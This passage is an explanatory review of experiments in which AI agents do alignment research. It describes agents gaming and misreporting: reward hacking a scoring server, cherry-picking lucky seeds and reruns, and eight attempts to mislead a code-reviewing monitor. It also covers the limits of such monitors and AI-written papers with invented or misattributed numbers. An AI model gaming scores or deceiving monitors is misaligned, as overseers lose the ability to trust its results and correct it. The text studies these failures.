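Each agent had its own workspace where it could write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their students' predictions to a server, which returned a PGR but never the correct labels. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. In a comparison run without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They reached a PGR almost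 three times the human PGR but well below 0.97.

The comparison with the two human researchers is uneven. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and ran for a total of 800 hours, equivalent to about 33 days without a break. Nobody knows what two people would have achieved with the same freedom and time.

### One of the discovered methods

One method, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others. It works like this:

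1. The strong model, before any training, picks the better reply in each pair. It does this several times, with different wording and with the replies in both orders.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of pairs, based on things like how confident the teacher was and whether the strong model agreed.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two opinions into a probability that each reply is the better one.
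4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and the process repeats.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on pairs like this one, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%,

so the method leans towards overruling the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 21% and the method mostly goes along with it.

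Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. That supports Leike's view that checking is easier than doing, at least for methods that people can test against correct labels. But the researchers think that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

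### What unlimited submissions do to the score

The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods rather than to judge the chosen one. When an agent submits hundreds of entries and keeps the best, that entry's score is partly due to luck.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and every entry is really a 64.6% student, with a true PGR of 0.23. Chance moves each score up or down by about 1.5 points. If the luck of each entry is independent, the best one will look like this on average:

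| Entries submitted | Best score | Apparent PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 66.9% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 68.4% | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 69.5% | 0.47 |

A thousand entries would roughly double the PGR without any improvement in the student. The real effect of picking the best entry would be smaller, because entries scored on the same questions tend to get lucky or unlucky together. But the agents sometimes did more than pick the best entry. In an extreme case, one agent tried many random seeds (arbitrary numbers that affect how a training run turns out), kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation, so gains from luck could accumulate over successive rounds.

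In this example, luck alone would give a score far below 0.97, so the agents probably found a method that works to some extent. But they selected it using the test itself, so 0.97 probably overstates how well it works.

Some entries were more clearly reward hacking. Besides cherry-picking seeds, the agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, used the scoring server to work out correct labels, and ran programs instead of judging them with the teacher's help as they were supposed to. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

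None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. So checking a method was quick, but making sure its score didn't come from a hack took several rounds of patches, even on a problem the researchers had designed to be hard to cheat on.

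### How well the methods worked elsewhere

Better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't been working on. The researchers applied two of the methods from the chat task to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relies heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which is much weaker on code.

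The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* focused on this, reporting in its headline that the results had "vanished in production".

That headline may be too strong. Anthropic wrote that it had tried the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues, in their more detailed account, identify it as the witness method, which scored 0.78. If the detailed account is right, this trial didn't test the method that scored 0.97. The researchers also suspect that making Sonnet 4 choose A or B without reasoning first was too crude a way to elicit its preferences and left too weak a signal to correct the teacher's labels.

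The result is still disappointing because a method for aligning AI has to work on the AI that a company wants to align. The researchers conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. They add that a standard check for such shortcuts, testing on questions chosen to differ from the training ones, would not have caught all of them. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these questions.

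Anthropic chose this problem partly because it hopes to use the answer. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train AI on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project, where people can give only weak supervision. But computing a PGR requires a ceiling, which requires correct labels, and nobody has a full set of those for a fuzzy task. Developers would have to trust that a method that worked on chat replies and mathematics also works on fuzzy tasks. That trust seems premature, given that the second-best method failed on code.

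### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a score that was harder to game. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, one kind at a time. These included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

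Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agent never saw the test questions, and it had to finish its paper before it saw the result, so it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards.

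The score is the percentage by which a method closes the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. In the earlier MASK example, training cut a model's rate of lying from 40% to 10%, which closes 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%.

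According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, the researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat the untrained models in almost all tests with Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing.

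These results answer reasonably well the simplest worry about the MASK example, that a model might only learn to recognise the test. A model that recognised only MASK questions would probably not have improved on a different deception benchmark or in scenarios Petri had newly generated. Several benchmarks seem necessary, because when the agents trained against only one, the result didn't generalise.

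The hidden benchmarks were fairly close to the visible ones, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that test the same underlying mechanism in a new setting. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instructions as different mechanisms, for example, so their deception result covers only the first. The agents, the monitor, the Petri auditor and the Petri judge were also all Claude models. If Claude models share a blind spot about what counts as deception, these checks might not reveal it.

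Capability tests were the weakest safeguard. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but at these sample sizes it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. The method against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic's summary said that Claude had found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but the tests can't establish that.

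### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

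The agents could repeatedly see a score and try again, which the researchers could not do. The agents also had roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure, so they would probably have won even if their average idea had been much worse. Chen and colleagues say they don't consider this a direct comparison, and that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability tests, which suggests that many of the human ideas needed a second attempt.

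Anthropic's summary of the deception result makes the agents' lead over the six human researchers look even larger. It compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of all the human ideas, which closed 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

The team also ran 30 searches that each began from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But all the agents had first read a survey of published human research, so the experiment tested only whether one more human idea helped.

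### Cheating in the August study

The monitor read the agents' code before each run. Afterwards, another monitor searched the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%:

| Kind of cheating | Methods | Share of flagged methods |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
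| Building training data to imitate the benchmark | 10 | 26% |
| Misleading the reviewer about a banned plan | 8 | 21% |

Some methods fall into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. No cheating was detected in the methods that the researchers reported.

Most of this resembles bad habits that human researchers share, such as repeating an experiment until it gives the desired result. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer are more worrying, because they involve deceiving the people and systems that check the work. They made up only 0.5% of all methods, but at that rate a laboratory that ran a million such experiments would expect about 5,000 attempts.

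The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The low figure therefore gives little reassurance about an agent that hides its intentions.

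### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In an early test of bootstrapping, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the gap in ability was small.

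Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 scores 72%.

The result is impressive for so little data, but the two figures are less comparable than they look, because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise its score on this same audit and 65% was its best attempt. Anthropic's usual training has to deal with many problems besides these ten. The company's claim that Sonnet 5's data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure has the same flaw, because it compares training for one audit with training for general use.

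The test shows that a slightly weaker model can improve a stronger one's behaviour on a measure that people have chosen. Nobody asked Sonnet 5 to judge whether its successor was safe, so the test doesn't show that the stronger model can be trusted with the next step in the chain.

### A narrower claim in the later version

The researchers later changed the title of the August study to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They removed the word "reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterised failures, meaning ones that people already know how to describe and measure. In the abstract, they changed the claim that the methods worked while "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

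A smaller change in the text is at least as important. The earlier version argued that this work was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." The later version says that pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations decide this, rather than open-ended human judgement. The revision is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks and decided what would count as deception. Using benchmarks moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where people can at least take their time.

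### When a fix makes something else worse

In the main August experiments, the evaluator scored each method only on the failure it was meant to fix and on the three capability tests, so a method that made a model more honest but also more willing to help with crimes could have passed.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Africa and Mani, of the UK's AI Security Institute, studied consistency training, which trains a model to respond similarly to related questions. In one version, they trained the model until its internal activity was about the same for a plain question as for the same question with an addition that tends to provoke bad behaviour. The method needs no human labels, so it appeals to developers who want to automate alignment training.

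They first trained open models to misbehave in one way, then applied consistency training and measured the behaviour again. The version just described reduced reward hacking by an average of 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani suspect the effect depends on how stable each behaviour is. Their sycophantic models nearly always gave the same kind of validation and praise, so training for consistency reinforced it. Reward hacks varied a lot from one attempt to the next, so the same training tended to remove them.

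This result shows that the same treatment can help one model and harm another, depending on what is wrong with each. The researchers induced each failure in separate models, so the result doesn't show that training reward hacking out of a model makes it sycophantic. The harm nearly vanished in models that had already been through ordinary instruction training. Across their methods for Meta's Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the raw versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained ones.

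Another of their results is closer to a side effect within a single model. Before consistency training, the models almost never complied with harmful requests on the StrongREJECT benchmark, with an average score of 0.003. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Many kinds of extra training can weaken a model's refusals, so training for consistency in particular may not be the cause. But a developer who looked only at reward hacking would have missed the rise in compliance.

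Some of the methods the AI agents discovered are forms of consistency training. One of the best from the April study, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies swapped places. PGR measures only whether the student picks the right reply, so it couldn't have revealed a side effect on honesty or harmfulness.

Chen and colleagues cite this research as their reason for having Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together and for rejecting any data that made one of the failures significantly worse. This is a sensible remedy for known failures, but it can't protect against damage to something nobody thought to measure, which was the skeptics' complaint about relying on scores.

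### Later benchmarks for alignment research

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) later tested agents on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one thing, such as text in Portuguese. Given a concept, an agent had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 candidates.

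The evaluator scored the agent's choice on three measures and compared it with a feature that human experts had chosen. The figures below are for the best agent on each measure, so they don't all come from the same agent.

| Measure | Best agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds to the concept, compared with other features | 75.35 | 100 |
| How well it distinguishes the concept from similar ones | 92.91 | 98.92 |
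| How much turning it up makes the model express the concept | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |

The agents did best at finding a feature that responds to Portuguese and not to English sentences about Portuguese, and were nearly as good as the experts at this. They were much worse at finding a feature that makes the model write in Portuguese, which was their weakest task. While searching, they could measure how features responded to text, but they had to infer the effect on the model's writing because the evaluator tested it only after they had submitted an answer.

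The experts had an advantage because some of their features came from a public collection that people had compiled for steering models, which probably explains part of the gap. But Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed a good test and then misread the result. This supports the skeptics a little, since interpreting results is a part of research that is hard to score.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published at the end of October, comes to a different conclusion about human ideas than the August study did. It reports on people and agents creating new benchmarks, and finds that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because agents in the August study only had to improve scores on existing benchmarks, whereas the job in the later work was to decide what to measure. Cotton-Barratt had predicted roughly this division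 when he classed the design of measures as conceptual research.

*Aligning Autoresearch* also introduces HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate reward hacks. The agents tested could not do this well enough, which is a concern for any laboratory that uses AI to monitor other AI, as Anthropic did in August.

No large, general benchmark for AI safety research exists yet. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, proposed one, but it is so far only an idea and has no results. The benchmark would collect tasks scored by a number that anyone can verify, such as making a model resist jailbreaks or finding a hidden flaw in a model during an audit. Human researchers would then have more time to choose measures and interpret surprising results.

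frmsaul hopes that laboratories would compete for the top score, as they do on benchmarks of general ability, and that people would learn which tasks they can delegate to which models. Competition probably would improve the scores. But the agents in the April study found hacks that none of the researchers had foreseen within a few days of work on a single problem, and companies training models to win a public contest would put far more pressure on the tasks. Such a benchmark would need hidden tests that its designers replace regularly.

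### Which predictions these experiments can test

These experiments are all close to what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. They show that an AI that sometimes cheats can still do useful alignment work. In both studies, the agents reward hacked but still found methods that worked on data they hadn't seen. This counts against the broadest form of the claim that an AI must be aligned before it can help. It doesn't affect the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, which is about AI more capable than the best human researchers, since nobody claims that Opus 4.8 is that capable.

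These experiments can also partly test whether AI research looks better than it is. The method that failed on code and the one that had no measurable effect on Sonnet 4 both scored well on the chat task, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been misled. In each case, the researchers discovered this by running another scored test. More tests can therefore reveal that a high score is misleading when somebody has the correct answers.

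These experiments can't test whether people would be misled when nobody has the answers, which is when Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble even without scheming. Nobody asked the agents to decide what a score implied about a model's behaviour in use, or to combine results into an overall safety assessment. In the August study, the agents had to write their papers before seeing the results, so people interpreted the results.

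The experiments also don't give a fair idea of how hard alignment research is to check in general. Anthropic says it deliberately picked an unusually suitable problem for the April study and that most alignment problems are not as neat. The August team included a benchmark only after checking by hand that its labels were accurate and that it provoked the behaviour in question. That was good practice, but it means that people had done much of the difficult checking before the agents started.

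A more demanding version of the same design could test the skeptics' claim more directly. Researchers could give the agents a benchmark with a flaw known only to the researchers, such as an honesty test that rewards vague answers. They could then see whether the agents report the flaw or simply raise the score, and whether reviewers of the agents' papers notice it.

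## Case studies of AI agents doing open-ended research

Most research has no score to optimize. Researchers have to decide what to measure, notice when an approach has failed and judge when the evidence is good enough to publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote.

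### Two unpublished questions

The two papers they used were unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well placed to judge the results. They wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute posed one question about language models' personas, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as being cautious or cheerful. The agent had to find out whether people can break a persona down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. This is alignment research because a model's persona can affect how readily it reward hacks.

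The other question, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to use the model's internal workings to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change in harmless ways.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments. Each could also get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper.

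People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did everything else themselves, including surveying the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, which turned out to be much too pessimistic.

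### Why the authors rejected both papers

David Africa of the AI Security Institute gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, a strong reject.

The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained models on small sets of text typical of each trait. It measured whether a trait had taken hold mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. Africa called this potentially circular. A model trained on text full of cheerful words will probably use more of them, whether or not its persona has changed in any deeper way. The agent later compared its method with a rival one on an equal training budget, and the result overturned its main claim.

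The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within fourteen hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, arguing that no alarm of the kind it had to build could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, so its finding about them was probably right, but the general conclusion didn't follow.

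Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so neither was short of resources. They also had plenty of warning, since the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The two agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

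The papers didn't convince anybody, so this differs from the failure Wentworth predicted. They were hard to read and had little to offer, but they were honest, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in the logs where a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. Seven of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the agents mostly gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them.

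One reason may be that nobody had trained the agents to satisfy these reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress if developers trained research agents on its verdicts, but they can't tell how reliable their own reviewer was, since it might reject every paper. Training on a reviewer's verdicts would also create the optimisation pressure that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

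### Which faults an outsider would have caught

The reviewing agent saw only the finished paper, so it is a useful stand-in for a reader without the authors' knowledge. It raised many of the objections that the authors later made.

| Kind of fault | Example | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak design | Measuring a trait by counting words typical of the training text | Only the paper; the reviewing agent raised it |
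| Overclaiming | Concluding from a few failed signals that no signal can work | Only the paper; the reviewing agent raised it |
| False claim | Describing the TabPFN alarm in two incompatible ways | A careful comparison of the main text with an appendix |
| Poor choice of question | Mapping five hand-picked traits without showing any use for the map | Partly the paper, partly knowing what would be useful |
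| Overstated novelty | Presenting an alarm that closely resembles two published ones | Knowledge of the earlier work |

An outsider could therefore have rejected both papers. The reviewing agent did less well at ranking its objections, listing the most damaging ones among many minor complaints. It was also too lenient, mostly recommending a weak reject where the authors saw no case for publication. This fits earlier research, cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), which found that AI reviews pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty.

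Only one result interested Africa, and its flaw may be the hardest to see. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The persona agent trained models only on the style of such answers and found that they didn't go on to misbehave. Africa thought this was new and unexpected. But he thought the agent had failed to produce bad behaviour, which is hard to produce even in good experiments, largely because its training sets were small. A safety team without his experience might have found the result reassuring.

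### A second model on the same question

The poor results might have come from OpenClaw, the open-source software that let the model act as an agent. So Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software.

The new agent made one clear improvement. It found and used data that had really changed over time or between places, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. It managed its money differently but no better, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small and it again made no original contribution, though it reported its negative result honestly.

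The problem isn't specific to one model or one piece of software, but it may be temporary. More reasoning clearly helped. In dry runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 produced much worse literature reviews and almost unreadable papers. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to run more questions on newer models.

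### Looking behind the finished paper

Larger audits have found more of the problems skeptics predicted, partly because they compared papers with the work behind them. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers, at about $9 each, on 13 areas of computer science. They first scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript and was also the most lenient reviewer in the shadow evaluations.

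A reviewing tool gave papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, an average score of 5.45 out of 10, which fell between its averages for human papers that a leading conference had accepted (5.59) and rejected (5.34). The tool's averages for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers had separated the same papers by 1.52. Because the tool's scores barely distinguished good human papers from bad ones, a high score for an AI paper meant little.

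Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers read the code and logs as well, and every agent's average score fell. Part of the fall may reflect stricter reviewers, since different AI systems did this round. The human inspection is firmer evidence. Two of the researchers checked each paper's numbers against the agent's own output files. They found mismatches in 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

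Error rates vary too widely for a single figure to describe AI research, and they probably also depend on the budget and instructions. The shadow evaluations gave a newer Claude model a far larger budget and told it to double-check its helpers' work, and they found no invented results in the final papers.

An unsupported number in an agent's paper may be a real result that the agent misreported, not one it made up. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) studied papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark on which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. For the study, people traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers to their source. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, an accuracy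 of 91% might be real but belong to a different model from the one the paper names.

These errors fit the skeptics' idea of slop rather well. The obvious test, a program that only searches the agent's files for each reported number, would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. A stricter program, which also checked that the context matched, approved 85 numbers and was right on 78 of them. But those 85 were only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the claims it didn't approve were sound.

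The pass rate of 21 in 135 is uncertain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the papers to a second AI judge, it passed twice as many as the first. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 open-ended machine learning tasks, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite its finding that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure also warrants caution, because it describes agents from 2025 and "invalid" covers much more than fabrication.

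In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which turn a topic into a finished paper, for four faults that can't be detected from any single number. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't know the answers from training.

In one experiment, the researchers checked whether the systems picked results by their scores on the test data, which is meant for final evaluation. They took five candidate results from a project, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst score. They left the training and validation scores, which a careful researcher would use to choose, unchanged. Both systems tended to follow the test scores, much as Anthropic's agents did in the April study.

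The other tests gave a more mixed picture:

- Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used part of a dataset or made up their own without mentioning it in the paper.
- Neither deliberately chose the most flattering measure, although their choices were often arbitrary.
- One system simply took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of its selections.
- The other chose the easiest benchmarks 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% when it couldn't.

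Luo and colleagues also tried to detect such faults with an AI auditor. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it read only the paper, which is little better than chance, and 74% of the time with the code and logs. Other researchers have started building tools for this. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes one that reads an agent's code, runs it, and checks the code and its results against the claims in the paper.

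These audits matter for the later stages of the plan, in which people act more like a funding body that reads reports. Many faults don't show up in the reports, including some that a program or a patient person can find in the files. A developer who keeps complete logs and has somebody check them is much better placed to catch these faults. But checking uses up some of the time the agents save, and it doesn't show whether the experiment was worth doing.

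### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

Leike's 2022 proposal relied on people being able to recognise a good alignment idea among many. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested something close to this for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas by other experts and by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and preferred the AI's. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, changing only the details of the experiments. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

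| Average overall score out of 10 | Idea only | After carrying it out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| 24 AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure that both studies used. The AI ideas also ended up with slightly lower scores, but with only 43 ideas that difference could easily be chance. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas by more than the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

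This is some of the best evidence that AI work can look better than it is, because the assignment was random and the reviewers didn't know who had the idea. It is also evidence against choosing the best of a million proposals by reading them. Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting at first tended to seem less exciting afterward. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may propose more workable ideas.

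Experts found out how good the ideas were only after somebody had done the research, which supports Wentworth's view that proposals are hard to evaluate. But AI may make this kind of checking much easier. The shadow evaluations suggest that agents can already do most of the engineering, so a laboratory could have them test many more ideas than people have time for. This would work for ideas that a small experiment can test, but it wouldn't help much with a proposal for aligning an AI that doesn't exist yet.

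Six of the 43 projects were about safety, and nine of the 117 papers in the audit by Zhang and colleagues were on interpretability. These samples are too small to show whether agents are better or worse at safety research than at other research. Of these cases, the persona question is closest to the work developers want to delegate, but it is still what Carlsmith calls normal science. Conceptual research by an agent would be harder to grade.

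### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI based the claim on its own metrics.

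The same report shows how much direction the intern gets. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the share is presumably higher for tasks that take days. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

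An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Fuzzy tasks are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the figures probably describe the more clearly defined tasks. The figures also don't distinguish between a researcher who stopped a serious mistake and one who changed her mind about what she wanted. And a task can count as a success even if it contains an unnoticed error, the kind skeptics worry about.

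OpenAI's figures are fairly consistent with the shadow evaluations. Agents do a great deal of useful work when someone who understands the project monitors it, and much less otherwise.

### How to compare AI errors with human ones

Two rejections out of two are very weak statistical evidence. If agents wrote an acceptable paper with probability *p*, they would fail twice in a row with probability (1 − *p*)². The median guess in the survey before the experiment was 30%, which gives a 49% chance of two failures. Even with a 75% success rate, the chance would be about 6%.

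The reviews and logs are more informative than the count. They show in detail that an agent can carry out all the engineering correctly and still abandon a promising idea after one tiny experiment and ignore repeated warnings, though they can't show how often this happens. The researchers chose the questions, and the reviewers were co-authors who knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Some of the team had already argued publicly that runaway AI progress is unlikely. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, and disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on an early conclusion.

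Error rates for AI papers also need a human baseline. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention that an automated tool checked about 250,000 statistics reported in human-written psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

For a fair test that combines the best features of these studies, researchers could give the same unpublished questions to AI agents and to people who hadn't worked on them, and allow both enough time and money. Experts would then look for serious errors in the papers, code and logs without knowing who had done the work. If 20% of human papers and 40% of AI papers had a serious error, the researchers would need about 80 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the AI rate were 30%, they would need about 290 of each. Kirgis and colleagues say in-depth grading takes experts days per paper.

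Even then, the experts would count only the errors they found. Suppose they found four serious errors per ten papers in both groups, but caught 80% of the human errors and only 50% of the AI's stranger ones. The real numbers would be five per ten human papers and eight per ten AI papers. To correct for this, the researchers would have to plant errors of both kinds and see how many the experts caught. They should also record which mistakes recur across the AI papers, because shared mistakes can do a lot of harm to a safety assessment.

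## Experiments on how well people and AI reviewers catch convincing errors

To measure how well reviewers check AI work, researchers need to know which parts of it are wrong. They therefore use questions with known answers, or plant errors themselves, and count how many errors the reviewers miss. In alignment research, often nobody knows the correct answers.

### People with three minutes and a persuasive model

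Wentworth predicted in 2022 that searching for research that looks good to a reviewer would reward tricks that fool the reviewer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested something similar on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a very common way to train chatbots. Developers build a reward model that predicts which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to get high scores from it.

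In one task, a language model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. They could look at the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had the right answers, so they could count how many of the model's wrong answers people approved before and after it went through RLHF.

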